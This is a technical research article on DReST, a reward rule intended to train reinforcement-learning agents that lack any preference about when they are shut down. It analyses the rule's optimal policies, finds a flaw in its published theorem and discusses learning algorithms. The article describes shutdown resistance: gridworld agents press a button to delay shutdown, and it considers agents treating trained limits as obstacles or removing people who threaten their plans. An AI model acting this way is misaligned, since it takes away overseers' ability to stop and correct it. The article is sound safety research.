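# What rewards that discount repeated trajectory lengths train into reinforcement-learning agents

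## The reward rule and three accounts of what it trains

Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) is a training rule that rewards artificial agents for doing a task well, but gives them less reward each time they repeat an earlier choice of how long to run before shutdown. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, and several co-authors developed it hoping to produce agents that have no preference about when they are shut down, and so no motive to resist shutdown. Agents trained with DReST learn to vary how long they run. This could be because they lack a preference, but at least two other explanations also fit the behaviour.

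In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. Some algorithms also learn value estimates, which predict the total reward (the return) that will follow a situation or action. A trajectory is one full run from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps it lasts.

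### Why the length of a run matters

The running example here is a small gridworld from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026). The agent moves up, down, left or right between cells. By default the run ends after two timesteps, long enough to reach a coin of value 2. One cell holds a button that delays shutdown by a timestep, and an agent that steps on it can reach a coin of value 4 instead. An agent given the ordinary reward for coins learns to press the button every time.

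That is harmless in a gridworld, but an agent that understands it can be switched off, and is able to prevent it, might apply the same lesson by resisting shutdown. If longer runs mean more of whatever the agent pursues, an early shutdown is a loss, and preventing it helps with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the engineering task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that, under some fairly mild conditions, an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. More patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

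So the designer wants an agent with no preference between the short run and the long run. The obvious approach is to make the agent rank them as exactly equal, but this is fragile. Suppose an agent ranks the short run with the 2-coin and the long run with the 4-coin as exactly equal. Replacing the 4-coin with a 5-coin would make it prefer the long run, and replacing it with a 3-coin would make it prefer the short run. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this a knife edge. It arises only if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for every pair of options, the agent ranks one as better than, worse than or exactly equal to the other.

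He proposes giving up completeness. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. In the gridworld, such an agent would prefer a long run with the 4-coin to a long run with nothing, so it could still do its task well. It would have no preference between a long run and a short one, however large the coins.

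This would be incoherent if a single number measured each option's worth, but Thornley uses ice cream to show that preferences can work differently. A person may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. This is a preference gap, a lack of preference that remains when one option is slightly improved. Thornley concedes that the analogy is limited. He would choose pistachio over mint with raisins, whereas POST requires a gap that no improvement or worsening can close.

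*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an outside assessment of this line of work, observes that resistance to shutdown often comes from attempts to extend a run for later gains, and that an agent with no preference for longer runs lacks this motive. Other motives might remain. It also takes further assumptions about how an agent handles risk to conclude that, if it has no preference between lengths, it will never give anything up to change the odds of shutdown.

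### The reward

Training for POST takes place in runs that Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call mini-episodes. One mini-episode is one trip through the gridworld. A series of mini-episodes in gridworlds that look identical to the agent makes up a meta-episode; theirs had 64 mini-episodes, and Cullen and colleagues used 32. The training code counts how often each length has come up so far in the meta-episode and starts again from zero with the next one. In mini-episode number i, collecting a coin earns

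reward = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · (c/m)

and every other action earns nothing.

The task part is the fraction c/m, where c is the coin's value and m is the most coin value the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. In the example, ignoring the time discount, m is 2 for the short run and 4 for the long run, so the best run of each length earns 1. Cullen and colleagues also gave the task to a language model as a multiple-choice question. One option, pressing the button and then taking the coin of value 2, earns only one half.

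The other factor penalizes repetition. The repeat discount, λ, is a constant strictly between 0 and 1, and both groups set it to 0.9 for their gridworld agents. The symbol a stands for the number of earlier mini-episodes in the meta-episode that had the length the agent has just chosen, and k for the number of available lengths, here two. If the i − 1 earlier mini-episodes had been split evenly, each length would have come up (i−1)/k times. The exponent therefore measures how far the chosen length is ahead of its even share, so the factor is below 1 when the length is ahead and above 1 when it is behind.

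Suppose the agent presses the button in the first mini-episode and collects the larger coin. The exponent is zero and it earns 1. If it does the same in the second, a is 1, the exponent is one half, and it earns about 0.95. If it instead leaves the button alone and takes the small coin, a is 0, the exponent is minus one half, and it earns about 1.05. This difference is small, but it compounds as the agent repeats the same length. After 31 long runs in a row, one more long run earns about 0.20 and a short run earns about 5.12.

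λ is easy to confuse with γ, the time discount that is standard in reinforcement learning. γ works inside a single run. At 0.95, the value in Thornley and colleagues' study, a coin that the agent collects one timestep later counts for 5 per cent less, which teaches it not to dawdle. λ works across runs, and depends only on how often a length has come up. The two meet in m, which both groups compute from γ-discounted coin values so that the slower trip to the larger coin does not tilt the comparison between lengths. Setting λ and m to 1 turns the rule back into the ordinary coin reward, which both groups use to train a default agent for comparison.

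The reward rule would not produce random choice if the agent could see the count. An agent that remembered its earlier runs could follow a fixed schedule. Over 32 mini-episodes, alternating between long and short gets a total reward of about 32.9, against about 15.9 for pressing the button every time. Thornley makes the general point with two standard results. If an agent can always tell which state it is in, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. But in some problems where part of the state is hidden, every optimal policy is stochastic.

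DReST hides only the record of past trajectory lengths from the agent. In the 2024 gridworlds, the agent observes its own coordinates and whether each coin and the button are still there, so it can tell whether it has pressed the button in the current run but not in earlier ones. The same route to the same coin can therefore yield a reward of 0.95 in one run and 1.05 in another, and the agent cannot observe why. It can spread its choices over both lengths only by randomising, and Thornley and colleagues prove that the policies with the highest expected return randomise evenly between them.

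The rule has changed slightly since Thornley posted it on the forum LessWrong on 23 February 2024, under the initials EJT. In that post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), the discount was λ^n, where n is the number of earlier runs of the same length. Under that version, rewards shrink over the series even for an agent that balances its choices perfectly. Subtracting (i−1)/k from n removes most of this drift. The first test followed in July 2024, with agents whose policy was a lookup table rather than a neural network. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Thornley and colleagues' study in December 2025.

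In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, extended the work to neural networks and a language model. Their paper had reached its fourth version by 9 July, and the revision changed the language-model experiments considerably. The April version used a small Llama model and questions about coins. The group's June 2026 post under the same title describes two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing between shorter and longer runs of office work, such as writing a policy memo to be scored out of ten.

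### Two scores and a definition

Both groups grade an agent on two numbers. The first, NEUTRALITY, is the Shannon entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths:

NEUTRALITY = − Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the length of the run and the sum goes over all the lengths l. With two lengths the maximum is 1 bit, at an even split, and the minimum is 0, when the agent always picks the same one. The measure is forgiving near the middle. An agent that presses the button 70 per cent of the time still scores 0.88, and one that presses it 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47.

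The second, USEFULNESS, is the share of available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

USEFULNESS = Σ Pr(L = l) · E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

Here C is the γ-discounted value of the coins collected, and the maximum is over all possible policies. An agent scores 1 if it always presses the button and takes the 4-coin, if it never presses it and takes the 2-coin, or if it presses it half the time at random and then takes the most valuable coin available. Measured by total coin value without the time discount, the random agent averages 3 per run and the agent that always presses the button gets 4. Thornley and colleagues reject this measure because maximizing it would require a preference for the longer run. An agent can therefore get a perfect USEFULNESS score while collecting, on average, a quarter less coin value than is available.

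The capital letters distinguish the scores from ordinary words, and NEUTRALITY from the Neutrality condition. That condition concerns risky choices and requires that the agent never give anything up to shift probability from one trajectory length to another. A high entropy score in a gridworld is at most evidence that an agent meets it.

The scores connect to POST through a definition of preference. Thornley and colleagues say that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. They set aside other possible meanings, such as representing X as more rewarding than Y or judging X to be better, on the grounds that behaviour is what matters for shutdown. Thornley is explicit that this is a technical term, and does not claim that preference in the everyday sense is only behaviour.

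The definition is workable if applied loosely. Most neural-network policies give every action a nonzero probability, so under a strict reading they would never count as preferring anything. In practice, the researchers treat a probability very close to 1 as a preference, and the 2024 post used "reliably" where the later papers use "deterministically". A 60/40 split counts as a lack of preference, just as an even split does.

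### Three accounts of the trained agent

After DReST training in the example gridworld, an agent presses the button about half the time and takes the best coin either way. One account, the designers' own, is that the agent has (a) a preference gap between short and long runs. If so, changing the size of a coin should not produce a preference between lengths. The agent should keep mixing if a 5-coin replaces the 4-coin, even though it would reliably take the 5-coin over the 4-coin in two runs of equal length. A gap does not imply any particular odds, so it is as consistent with pressing the button 40 per cent of the time as 50.

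On account (b), training has produced a stochastic policy whose probabilities follow from the reward. A DReST agent mixes because repetition lowers its reward, much as a footballer taking penalties mixes left and right, in proportions that depend on how often each succeeds, because a predictable kicker does worse. The footballer may still think one side is better. Account (b) predicts that the agent's probabilities can be calculated from λ and the coins, and will change when those change. If the divisor m is removed, so that the larger coin earns more reward, the agent should lean towards the button, and more heavily the closer λ is to 1. Thornley and colleagues rely on this relationship when they suggest lowering λ wherever the rewards for different lengths are hard to equalise. A gap in the agent's preferences is consistent with such changes in probability but gives no reason to expect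 them.

Account (c) is the least favourable to the method. Training might leave the agent's value estimates unchanged and add a learned rule to randomise when choosing between trajectory lengths. The agent would still value the long run with the 4-coin more highly. We would then expect to find that ranking inside the network, and to see it determine the agent's choices again in situations that look unlike those that trigger the rule.

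Account (c) is more plausible for language models than for the simplest learning algorithms in this literature. A language model already has inclinations from earlier training that a rule could be added to, while the simplest algorithms store only action probabilities, with no value estimates underneath. Before any DReST training, Qwen3-8B put an average probability of 0.995 on the longer run in Cullen and colleagues' revised tests.

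Thornley's 2024 post offers some support for this worry, though he directs part of it at a rival proposal. He warns that an agent's trained-in aversion to tampering with its shutdown button might be only an "outer shell", which the agent treats as an obstacle to get around, like a fear of heights. A critic could raise the same concern about trained-in randomness. Thornley also considers the objection that a neural network's randomness is superficial, because the network computes fixed probabilities and a random draw comes only at the end. He replies that the agent still lacks a preference as he defines it, and that what matters is whether it would give something up to change the odds.

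A commenter under the post argued that the reward encourages an agent to pick a length at random at the outset and then plan carefully for a run of that length, and that an agent with such a plan would have reason to remove a person who threatened to upset it. Cullen and colleagues also describe a POST agent in a predictable environment as first choosing a length stochastically and then taking the best trajectory of that length. They disagree with the commenter about what happens when the agent can no longer decide the length.

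The three accounts can all be true of the same agent. Because the designers define preference by behaviour, (a) can hold whatever process produces that behaviour. An agent could lack a preference in their sense, choose between short and long runs at odds set by the reward, and do so by applying a rule on top of estimates that still favour long runs. Watching it collect coins would not show which of these descriptions is most fundamental. A more informative test is whether an agent will give up a little of its coin value to make an early shutdown less likely. If it has a preferential gap, then under some assumptions about risk it should decline. If its estimates still favour the long run, it should accept when the loss is small enough. Account (b) makes no prediction, because the reward that set the agent's odds never involved trading coin value for a change in them.

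## Which choice probabilities earn the most reward

If the reward determines an agent's probabilities of choosing each length, as account (b) claims, then we can calculate them before training starts. As an example, we use the gridworld with the button, a meta-episode of two runs, and λ = 0.9. We assume the agent always collects the best coin for the length it has chosen, so the task part of the reward is always 1 and only the repetition factor varies.

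The agent earns 1 in the first run whichever length it picks. In the second run, it earns about 0.949 if it repeats that length, for a total of 1.949, and about 1.054 if it switches, for a total of 2.054. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run repeats itself half the time, so its expected total is the average of the two totals, 2.001.

An agent that has to use the same odds in both runs does best with even odds. If it picks the long run with probability p, it repeats itself with probability p² + (1−p)², which is smallest when p is one half.

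If the agent could see the count, it could alternate between choices, which would beat a fair coin by as much as a fair coin beats always making the same choice. A similar problem in decision theory is that of the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

A recurrent network could tell the runs apart if it carried information from one run to the next, and a language model could do so if its context included its earlier answers. The same reward would then favour a fixed schedule of long and short runs. By the designers' behavioural definition, an agent following that schedule would prefer the long run on some occasions and the short run on others, and would never lack a preference.

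### The expected return over many runs

The two-run calculation extends to any number of runs. Suppose the agent picks the long run with probability p each time, and consider a run that comes after j others. Each earlier long run multiplies the current reward for choosing long by λ, and each earlier short run leaves it alone. On average, then, an earlier run contributes a factor of pλ + (1−p), which equals 1 − p(1−λ). The choices are independent, so j earlier runs contribute that factor to the power j. The reward for choosing short works the same way, with 1−p in place of p. The even-share term in the exponent adds a factor of λ^(−j/2) in both cases. Weighting the two rewards by their probabilities and adding up over n runs gives

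expected return = Σ λ^(−j/2) · [ p(1 − p(1−λ))^j + (1−p)(1 − (1−p)(1−λ))^j ], for j from 0 to n−1.

This formula is not in the published papers, but it follows from their reward rule without further assumptions. The probability p refers to the whole run, not to any single move. For example, an agent that passes the button twice, and presses it with probability 0.29 each time it has the chance, gets a long run about half the time. Thornley and colleagues make the same point about a gridworld they call Royal Road, where the choice of length is spread over many moves and maximizing reward does not require even odds at any particular cell.

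For 32 runs at λ = 0.9, choosing between the two lengths with even odds gives an expected return of 32.70. Odds of 40/60 reduce it to 32.18 and odds of 30/70 to 30.57, so a moderate bias loses little reward. Always choosing the same length reduces it to 15.88, less than half the return from even odds.

### The theorem

Thornley and colleagues show in their Theorem 5.1 that, for every meta-episode of more than one run, any policy that maximises expected return under the DReST reward has maximal USEFULNESS and maximal NEUTRALITY. Such a policy collects all the coin value available for whichever length it chooses, and it chooses every available length equally often. They prove the result for each score separately.

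The USEFULNESS half follows from two facts about the repetition factor: it is always positive, and it depends only on which lengths the agent has chosen, not on the coins it collects. So whatever odds an agent uses between lengths, it earns more reward by collecting a larger share of the coins within each length. A policy that leaves coins behind in a length it sometimes chooses is therefore not optimal.

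The NEUTRALITY half of the result depends on dividing by m, the most coin value available for the chosen length. Runs of the same length share the same m, so dividing by it does not change their ranking. The division also makes the best long run and the best short run earn the same, so the agent has no reason to favour either except the record of its past choices.

Without the divisor, the longer run in the example would earn twice as much as the shorter one, and the best policy over two runs at λ = 0.9 would be to press the button every time. If the longer run earned only 5 per cent more, the agent would do best to choose it about 73 per cent of the time. Once the advantage reached roughly 11 per cent, it would do best to choose the longer run every time.

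Unequal rewards shift the best choice probabilities much less in longer meta-episodes. Over 32 runs, if a long run is worth twice as much as a short one, the agent earns the most by choosing long runs about 54 per cent of the time. If short runs earned nothing, the agent should still choose them about 35 per cent of the time, because each short run raises the even share and therefore the reward for the next long run.

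This matters because m may be hard to calculate outside a gridworld. Thornley and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples of the returns agents actually get. Cullen and colleagues add that a rough approximation is enough to keep the agent's choice clearly random, which is a weaker requirement than even odds.

Given m, the proof that even odds are best changes an uneven policy one run at a time. It starts with a policy that chooses length x more often than length y in every run. It then makes x and y equally likely in the last run, then in the last two runs, and so on back to the first. A real agent could not follow the policies in between, because it cannot tell the runs apart, but the proof uses them only for comparison. The authors argue that every step raises the expected return, so the fully balanced policy earns more than the original.

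### Where even odds stop being best

The formula disagrees with the theorem once the meta-episode is long enough. These are expected returns at λ = 0.9 with two lengths, rounded to two decimals or fewer:

| Runs | Always one length | 30/70 odds | 50/50 odds | Best odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 50/50 |
| 32 | 15.88 | 30.57 | 32.70 | 50/50 |
| 64 | 18.82 | 67.60 | 66.88 | 32/68, earning 67.62 |
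| 128 | 19.46 | 248.9 | 140.0 | about 10/90, earning 558 |

At 64 runs, the number Thornley and colleagues used in their main experiment, an agent earns slightly more by choosing one length about a third of the time than by choosing both equally often. Either length can be the less frequent one, since the formula gives the same total for p and 1−p. At 128 runs, the best policy earns about four times as much as choosing both equally often.

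The reason is clearest when λ is very close to zero and there are five runs. Almost all the expected return then comes from the event that the first four runs have the same length and the fifth has the other. The exponent for the fifth run is then 0 − 4/2, so the reward is λ^(−2), which is 10,000 if λ is 0.01. This event has probability p(1−p)^4 + (1−p)p^4, which is 1/16 when p = 1/2 and 1/12 when p ≈ 0.21. An agent that rarely chooses one length is more likely to have it still unused on the last run, when it earns the largest reward.

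The same effect is weaker at λ = 0.9. Over 64 runs, the agent with 32/68 odds earns less than the fair-coin agent in every run from the second to the 41st. It earns more from the 42nd on, and its expected reward in the last run is 1.36, compared with 1.09 for the fair-coin agent. By then it has chosen its rarer length about 11 fewer times than an even split would give, so choosing that length earns more than three times the basic reward.

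### The step that fails

Two neighbouring policies in the proof's chain differ in only one run, called run a. Balancing the odds in run a makes the agent less likely to pick the length that is already ahead. This raises the immediate part of the return, as the proof requires.

Balancing run a also affects every later run, through the counts. Thornley and colleagues assert in their inequality (10) that this effect is zero or positive. Their reason is that both policies choose either x or y with the same total probability in each run. But that equality fixes only the combined count of the two lengths, and the later rewards also depend on how that count is split between x and y.

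The problem appears with just three runs. Suppose the first run is long, the second is either long or short, and a fair coin toss decides the length of the third. After two long runs, the third earns 0.9 if it is long and 1.111 if it is short, an average of 1.006. After one run of each length, the third earns 1 either way, so its average reward is higher after the uneven history.

This holds in general because λ^N is convex in the count N, so its average over two unequal counts is higher than its value at their midpoint. For every run after the first, as long as more runs follow, balancing the choice probabilities therefore lowers the later rewards, and the inequality has the wrong sign.

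In short meta-episodes, the immediate gain is larger than this loss. In the three-run example, switching in the second run gains about 0.105 at once and loses 0.006 afterwards. When there are many later runs, the small losses add up and can exceed the gain. The returns at 64 runs show that the theorem is false, which the faulty step in its proof does not show by itself.

The fault does not lie in the basic idea of discounting repeats. Thornley's first version of the rule, which did not subtract the even share, is free of it. If an agent chose a length N times, those runs earned 1 + λ + … + λ^(N−1) in total, whenever in the series they came. Each extra repeat added less than the one before, so a balanced record was best. The expected return under that rule is

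[ 2 − (1 − p(1−λ))^n − (1 − (1−p)(1−λ))^n ] / (1−λ),

which is highest at p = 1/2 for any λ between 0 and 1 and any number of runs above one. For the original reward, then, the theorem is true.

Subtracting the even share fixed a defect in that rule. Without it, a fair-coin agent's 64th run would have earned only about 0.04 on average with λ = 0.9, leaving almost no signal to learn from. But the subtraction multiplies the reward in run i by λ^(−(i−1)/k), which grows throughout the meta-episode and reaches about 28 by the 64th run. Because later runs carry more weight, total reward depends on when the agent uses each length as well as how often, and saving one length for later runs becomes worthwhile.

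An agent able to keep count can therefore earn more than it would by alternating, except in the very shortest meta-episodes. Over 32 runs, alternating earns 32.87, while choosing the long run 21 times in a row and then the short run 11 times earns 38.95.

A designer could repair the theorem by making the penalty linear, so that the discount factor drops by a fixed amount for each run a length is ahead of its even share. Uneven counts would then have no effect on the average later reward, and even odds would always be best. But a linear factor can fall below zero when one length gets far ahead, and the agent would then earn more by leaving coins behind. The USEFULNESS half of the proof relies on the exponential factor always being positive, but that factor is also convex, which breaks the NEUTRALITY half.

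Another option is to cap the reward. Thornley and colleagues capped it at 5 in a separate set of experiments that varied λ and the number of runs, because very large rewards made training unstable. They write that λ should be low enough and the meta-episode long enough to encourage varied choices, but not so low or so long that the rewards become huge. By the formula, huge rewards also change which policy is best, which is a second reason to avoid them. Under a cap, an agent gains nothing by making a length rarer once the reward for that length has reached the cap, and in extremely long meta-episodes the best choice probabilities move back towards even.

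### What remains of the result

A weaker theorem does hold. If n(1−λ) is at most 2, spreading the probability evenly gives the highest total reward, however many lengths there are. This is because each length contributes a term p(1 − p(1−λ))^j to the reward in a given run, and under that condition every such term after the first run is concave in p. At λ = 0.9, the theorem covers meta-episodes of up to 20 runs. For two lengths, direct calculation shows that even odds remain best up to 58 runs, but not from 59 on. At λ = 0.5, they stop being best after 10 runs. This happens eventually for every λ between 0 and 1, because the multiplier keeps growing.

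Cullen and colleagues trained their gridworld agents with 32 runs and λ = 0.9, so those agents are well inside the range where even odds earn the most reward. The agents that Thornley and colleagues trained with 64 runs are just outside it. The theorem is worded the same in the December 2025 journal version and the 11 May 2026 revision, and neither includes a correction. In their June 2026 post, Cullen and colleagues give the reward without restating the theorem.

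This probably doesn't matter much for the designers' purpose at their own settings. Giving a little probability to a length the agent never chose always raises the return, so with more than one run every optimal policy still randomises over all the available lengths. By the behavioural definition, an agent with 32/68 odds lacks a preference just as one with 50/50 odds does, and the 32/68 agent has a NEUTRALITY score of 0.90.

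The best policy for 128 uncapped runs scores about 0.45. It chooses the same length nine times in ten, which looks a lot like a preference. Someone who lengthened the meta-episode to strengthen the incentive for variety could therefore end up rewarding agents for mostly repeating one choice.

The result is mixed for account (b). The optimal probabilities follow from the reward, and they depend on λ, the number of runs and the coin values in ways unrelated to any lack of preference. But the trained agents did not quite adopt those probabilities. The DReST agents of Thornley and colleagues finished with a mean NEUTRALITY of 0.9945 in the main gridworld, so they chose between lengths more evenly than the policy with the highest return does. One possible reason is that a learning algorithm that credits each choice only with the reward from the same run would not count the bonus that keeping a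 length rare earns in later runs.

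## How policy-gradient and value-based learners respond

An agent will find the odds that earn the most over a meta-episode only if its learning algorithm accounts for the whole meta-episode's reward. Many algorithms credit a choice only with the reward from the run in which the agent made it. Under DReST, such an algorithm pushes the agent towards even odds, including in long meta-episodes where uneven odds would earn more.

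The outcome also depends on what the algorithm learns. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ivanov, 2019) surveys two main families. Value-based algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the return that follows each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Unlike a standard value-based learner, a policy-gradient learner can settle on a mixture of long and short runs.

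### The update for a single choice

Suppose a single adjustable number, θ, controls the choice of length, so that the agent picks the long run with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each run, REINFORCE changes θ to make the agent's latest choice more likely, in proportion to the reward. For this form of p, the step is (1−p) times the reward after a long run, and −p times the reward after a short one. Long runs happen with probability p and short runs with probability 1−p, so the expected step is proportional to

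p(1−p) · R_long − (1−p)p · R_short = p(1−p) · (R_long − R_short),

where R_long and R_short are the expected rewards for each length. DReST rewards are never negative, so every run that earns something makes its own length more likely. The agent drifts towards whichever length earns more on average.

We can calculate those averages from the reward rule. If the agent keeps the same odds for n runs and always collects the best coin, a long run earns on average

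A(p) = (1/n) Σ λ^(−j/2) · (1 − p(1−λ))^j, for j from 0 to n−1,

and a short run earns A(1−p). A(p) falls as p rises, because an agent that often picks long runs usually finds that length already ahead. With λ = 0.9 and 32 runs, an agent that picks the long run 70 per cent of the time earns about 0.75 per long run and 1.44 per short run, so the update lowers p. At 30 per cent the two averages swap, and the update raises p. They are equal only at p = 1/2. The learner therefore comes to rest at even odds for any λ between 0 and 1 and any meta-episode of more than one run.

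The factor p(1−p) makes the pull weak when the agent is nearly certain. At p = 0.995, Qwen3-8B's average before training, short runs would receive about five times as much reward as long ones over 32 runs. But the expected step is only about a fifteenth of its size at p = 0.7, because the agent rarely tries a short run. About 85 per cent of its meta-episodes would contain none. Thornley and colleagues guarded against this in their gridworlds by forcing exploration. Their agents initially made a random move half the time, and this share fell gradually to one in a thousand.

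The same argument applies to real policies, which have more than one parameter. If the agent spreads its choice over several moves, the expected change in each parameter is the same reward difference multiplied by that parameter's effect on p. The result is less simple for a neural network that learns many gridworlds at once, because the gridworlds share parameters. Updates that favour long runs in one gridworld can cancel updates that favour short runs in another, so the network can stop changing without choosing long and short runs equally often in either one.

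### How far the credit reaches

Choosing a long run also lowers the reward for later long runs and raises the reward for later short ones. An algorithm that credits each choice with all the reward earned in the rest of the meta-episode would account for these effects. At λ = 0.9 and 32 runs, they don't change the split at which the learner settles. At 64 runs, total return peaks at splits of 32/68 and 68/32, so such a learner would drift away from an even split, while one that credits each choice only with the reward from its own run would return to it.

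REINFORCE can credit an action with rewards from its own mini-episode alone or from later ones in the meta-episode too, depending on where the programmer ends an episode. Thornley and colleagues remark that the meta-episode is closer to what the field usually calls an episode, which might suggest the wider credit, but their description of training suggests that credit stays within each mini-episode. They define a separate return for each mini-episode, and attribute the speed of DReST training to this return's dependence on both the length chosen and the coins collected. They also write that grouping mini-episodes into meta-episodes makes no difference to the default agents. If credit had crossed between mini-episodes, the grouping would at least have changed how noisy those agents' updates were.

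Their results also weakly support confined credit. A NEUTRALITY of 0.9945 corresponds to odds of about 54/46, well short of 32/68. But the peaks are only about 1 per cent higher than the return from even odds, so a learner with full credit might also have taken a long time to move away from an even split.

PPO and A2C are policy-gradient algorithms that also train a critic, which predicts returns. Cullen and colleagues ran both with Stable-Baselines3, a software library that stops passing credit backwards wherever the environment signals the end of an episode. If their gridworld gives that signal at each shutdown, as is usual, credit stays within each run. If it gives the signal only at the end of the meta-episode, some credit passes from later runs to earlier ones, fading by 1 per cent per timestep in A2C and about 6 per cent in PPO at their settings. Their gridworld results cannot show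 which of these happened, because with 32 runs and λ = 0.9 both kinds of credit train agents towards even odds.

The case is clearest for RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), the algorithm that Cullen and colleagues adapted for language models. It has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers' rewards. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the documentation for the software they used, gives the quantity that drives each update as

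advantage of answer i = reward of answer i − average reward of the other answers in its group.

This formula does not credit an earlier answer with the rewards of later ones. Cullen and colleagues changed the reward calculation and repeated each prompt 32 times to form a meta-episode. In the April version, the model gave four answers at a time and updated after each group, for eight updates per meta-episode.

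RLOO assumes that the average reward of the other answers is independent of the answer being compared with it. DReST breaks this assumption if the count advances within a group, because a long answer then lowers the reward of any later long answer and so changes the average it is compared with. This affects at most three other answers, while the count builds up over all 32. Choosing long and short with equal probability is still an equilibrium, because swapping the labels "long" and "short" changes nothing.

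The April language model gives a second comparison between the two kinds of credit. Cullen and colleagues used λ = 0.8 to speed up its training. At that value, a policy of about 30/70 maximizes total return over 32 runs and would have a NEUTRALITY of about 0.88. The model scored 0.966 on new prompts, closer to the even odds expected from RLOO's confined credit.

### Coins of unequal value

Unequal coins separate the two kinds of credit much more sharply. Suppose the best coin is worth x in a long run and 1 in a short run, and the designer does not divide by m. A learner with confined credit rests where the two lengths earn the same on average:

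x · A(p) = A(1−p), so x = A(1−p) / A(p).

This gives the coin value at which a learner would settle on any given odds. As x rises, the agent chooses long runs more often, until repetition lowers their reward to that of the short runs.

Mixing stops when long runs earn more even for an agent that always chooses them. For such an agent, successive long runs earn x times 1, λ^(1/2), λ, and so on, while a short run in the same positions would earn 1, λ^(−1/2), λ^(−1), and so on. The second series is the first in reverse order, multiplied by λ^(−(n−1)/2), so the threshold is

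x = λ^(−(n−1)/2).

For λ = 0.9 and n = 64, this is 27.6. By symmetry, the agent stops making long runs entirely when x falls below 1/27.6, or about 0.036. The table compares the odds at which the agent settles with the odds that maximise total return.

| Value of long-run coin (x) | Long-run share, confined credit | NEUTRALITY | Long-run share, maximum total return | NEUTRALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
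| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.32 or 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The two columns of odds move in opposite directions. A learner with confined credit picks the more valuable length more often, but an agent should pick it only about a quarter of the time to maximise total return over 64 runs. This is because the bonus for keeping a length rare is largest for the length with the bigger coin.

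Thornley and colleagues trained agents under nearly these conditions. They removed the divisor m, kept λ at 0.9, switched off the time discount, and drew x from between 0.01 and 100. They report that NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 for every x from 0.1 to 10. Under confined credit, NEUTRALITY should fall below 0.5 when x is above about 13.5 or below about 0.07, slightly outside the reported range. If the agents had maximised total return, they would never have scored below about 0.79, however large the coin, and the researchers would have had little reason to report a limited range or to suggest lowering λ to widen it.

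Under the threshold formula, that range depends strongly on λ. With 64 runs, raising λ to 0.95 cuts the threshold to about 5, and lowering it to 0.8 raises the threshold to more than 1,000. Halving the meta-episode to 32 runs at λ = 0.9, the settings Cullen and colleagues used in their gridworlds, lowers the threshold to about 5.1, so an error in estimating m matters more there. If the designer overestimated the best short run's value by a factor of two, the long run would in effect be worth twice as much. The agent would then choose long runs 71 per cent of the time, although choosing them 54 per cent of the time would earn the most.

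This changes what account (b) should predict. The agent's odds follow from the reward, but calculating them also requires knowing how the algorithm assigns credit. A designer who knew only the reward function and assumed that training would maximise it would predict that the agent leans the wrong way for coins worth 2, 5 or 10.

### Why picking the highest estimate cannot produce a mixture

A value-based learner keeps an estimate for each action and, apart from occasional exploration, takes the action with the highest one. Unless two estimates tie exactly, it makes the same choice every time. An agent that can see the full state loses no reward by doing this. Ivanov assumes full observability throughout and notes that without it, an algorithm generally needs some kind of memory, which agents deliberately lack in DReST.

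*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan, 1994) shows that for agents in this position, which have no memory and cannot tell some states apart, the best stochastic policy can beat the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. For example, suppose two rooms look identical, but turning left earns a point in one and loses a point in the other, and turning right does the opposite. The agent moves to the other room when it earns a point and stays where it is when it loses one. An agent that always turns left earns at most one point, then loses a point on every later turn. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin breaks even on average.

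Johannes Müller and Guido Montúfar showed in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2022) that the expected reward of a memoryless policy is a ratio of polynomials in its probabilities. Their degree depends on how much the observations hide, and the ratio can have several peaks. DReST's total return is a related finite-horizon function, a polynomial in p, and at 64 runs it has two peaks even in the simplest case.

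In a short example of Q-learning, λ is 0.9, task rewards are equal, and the learner's estimates start at 1.00 for a long run and 0.99 for a short one. After each run, the learner moves the estimate for the length it chose halfway towards the reward it received (a step size of 0.5) and leaves the other estimate unchanged. Each run involves a single choice, so there is no later value to add to the reward.

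| Run | Estimate for long | Estimate for short | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.990 | long | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.990 | long | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.990 | short | 1.111 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 1.051 | short | 1.054 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 1.052 | short | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.974 | 1.026 | short | 0.949 |
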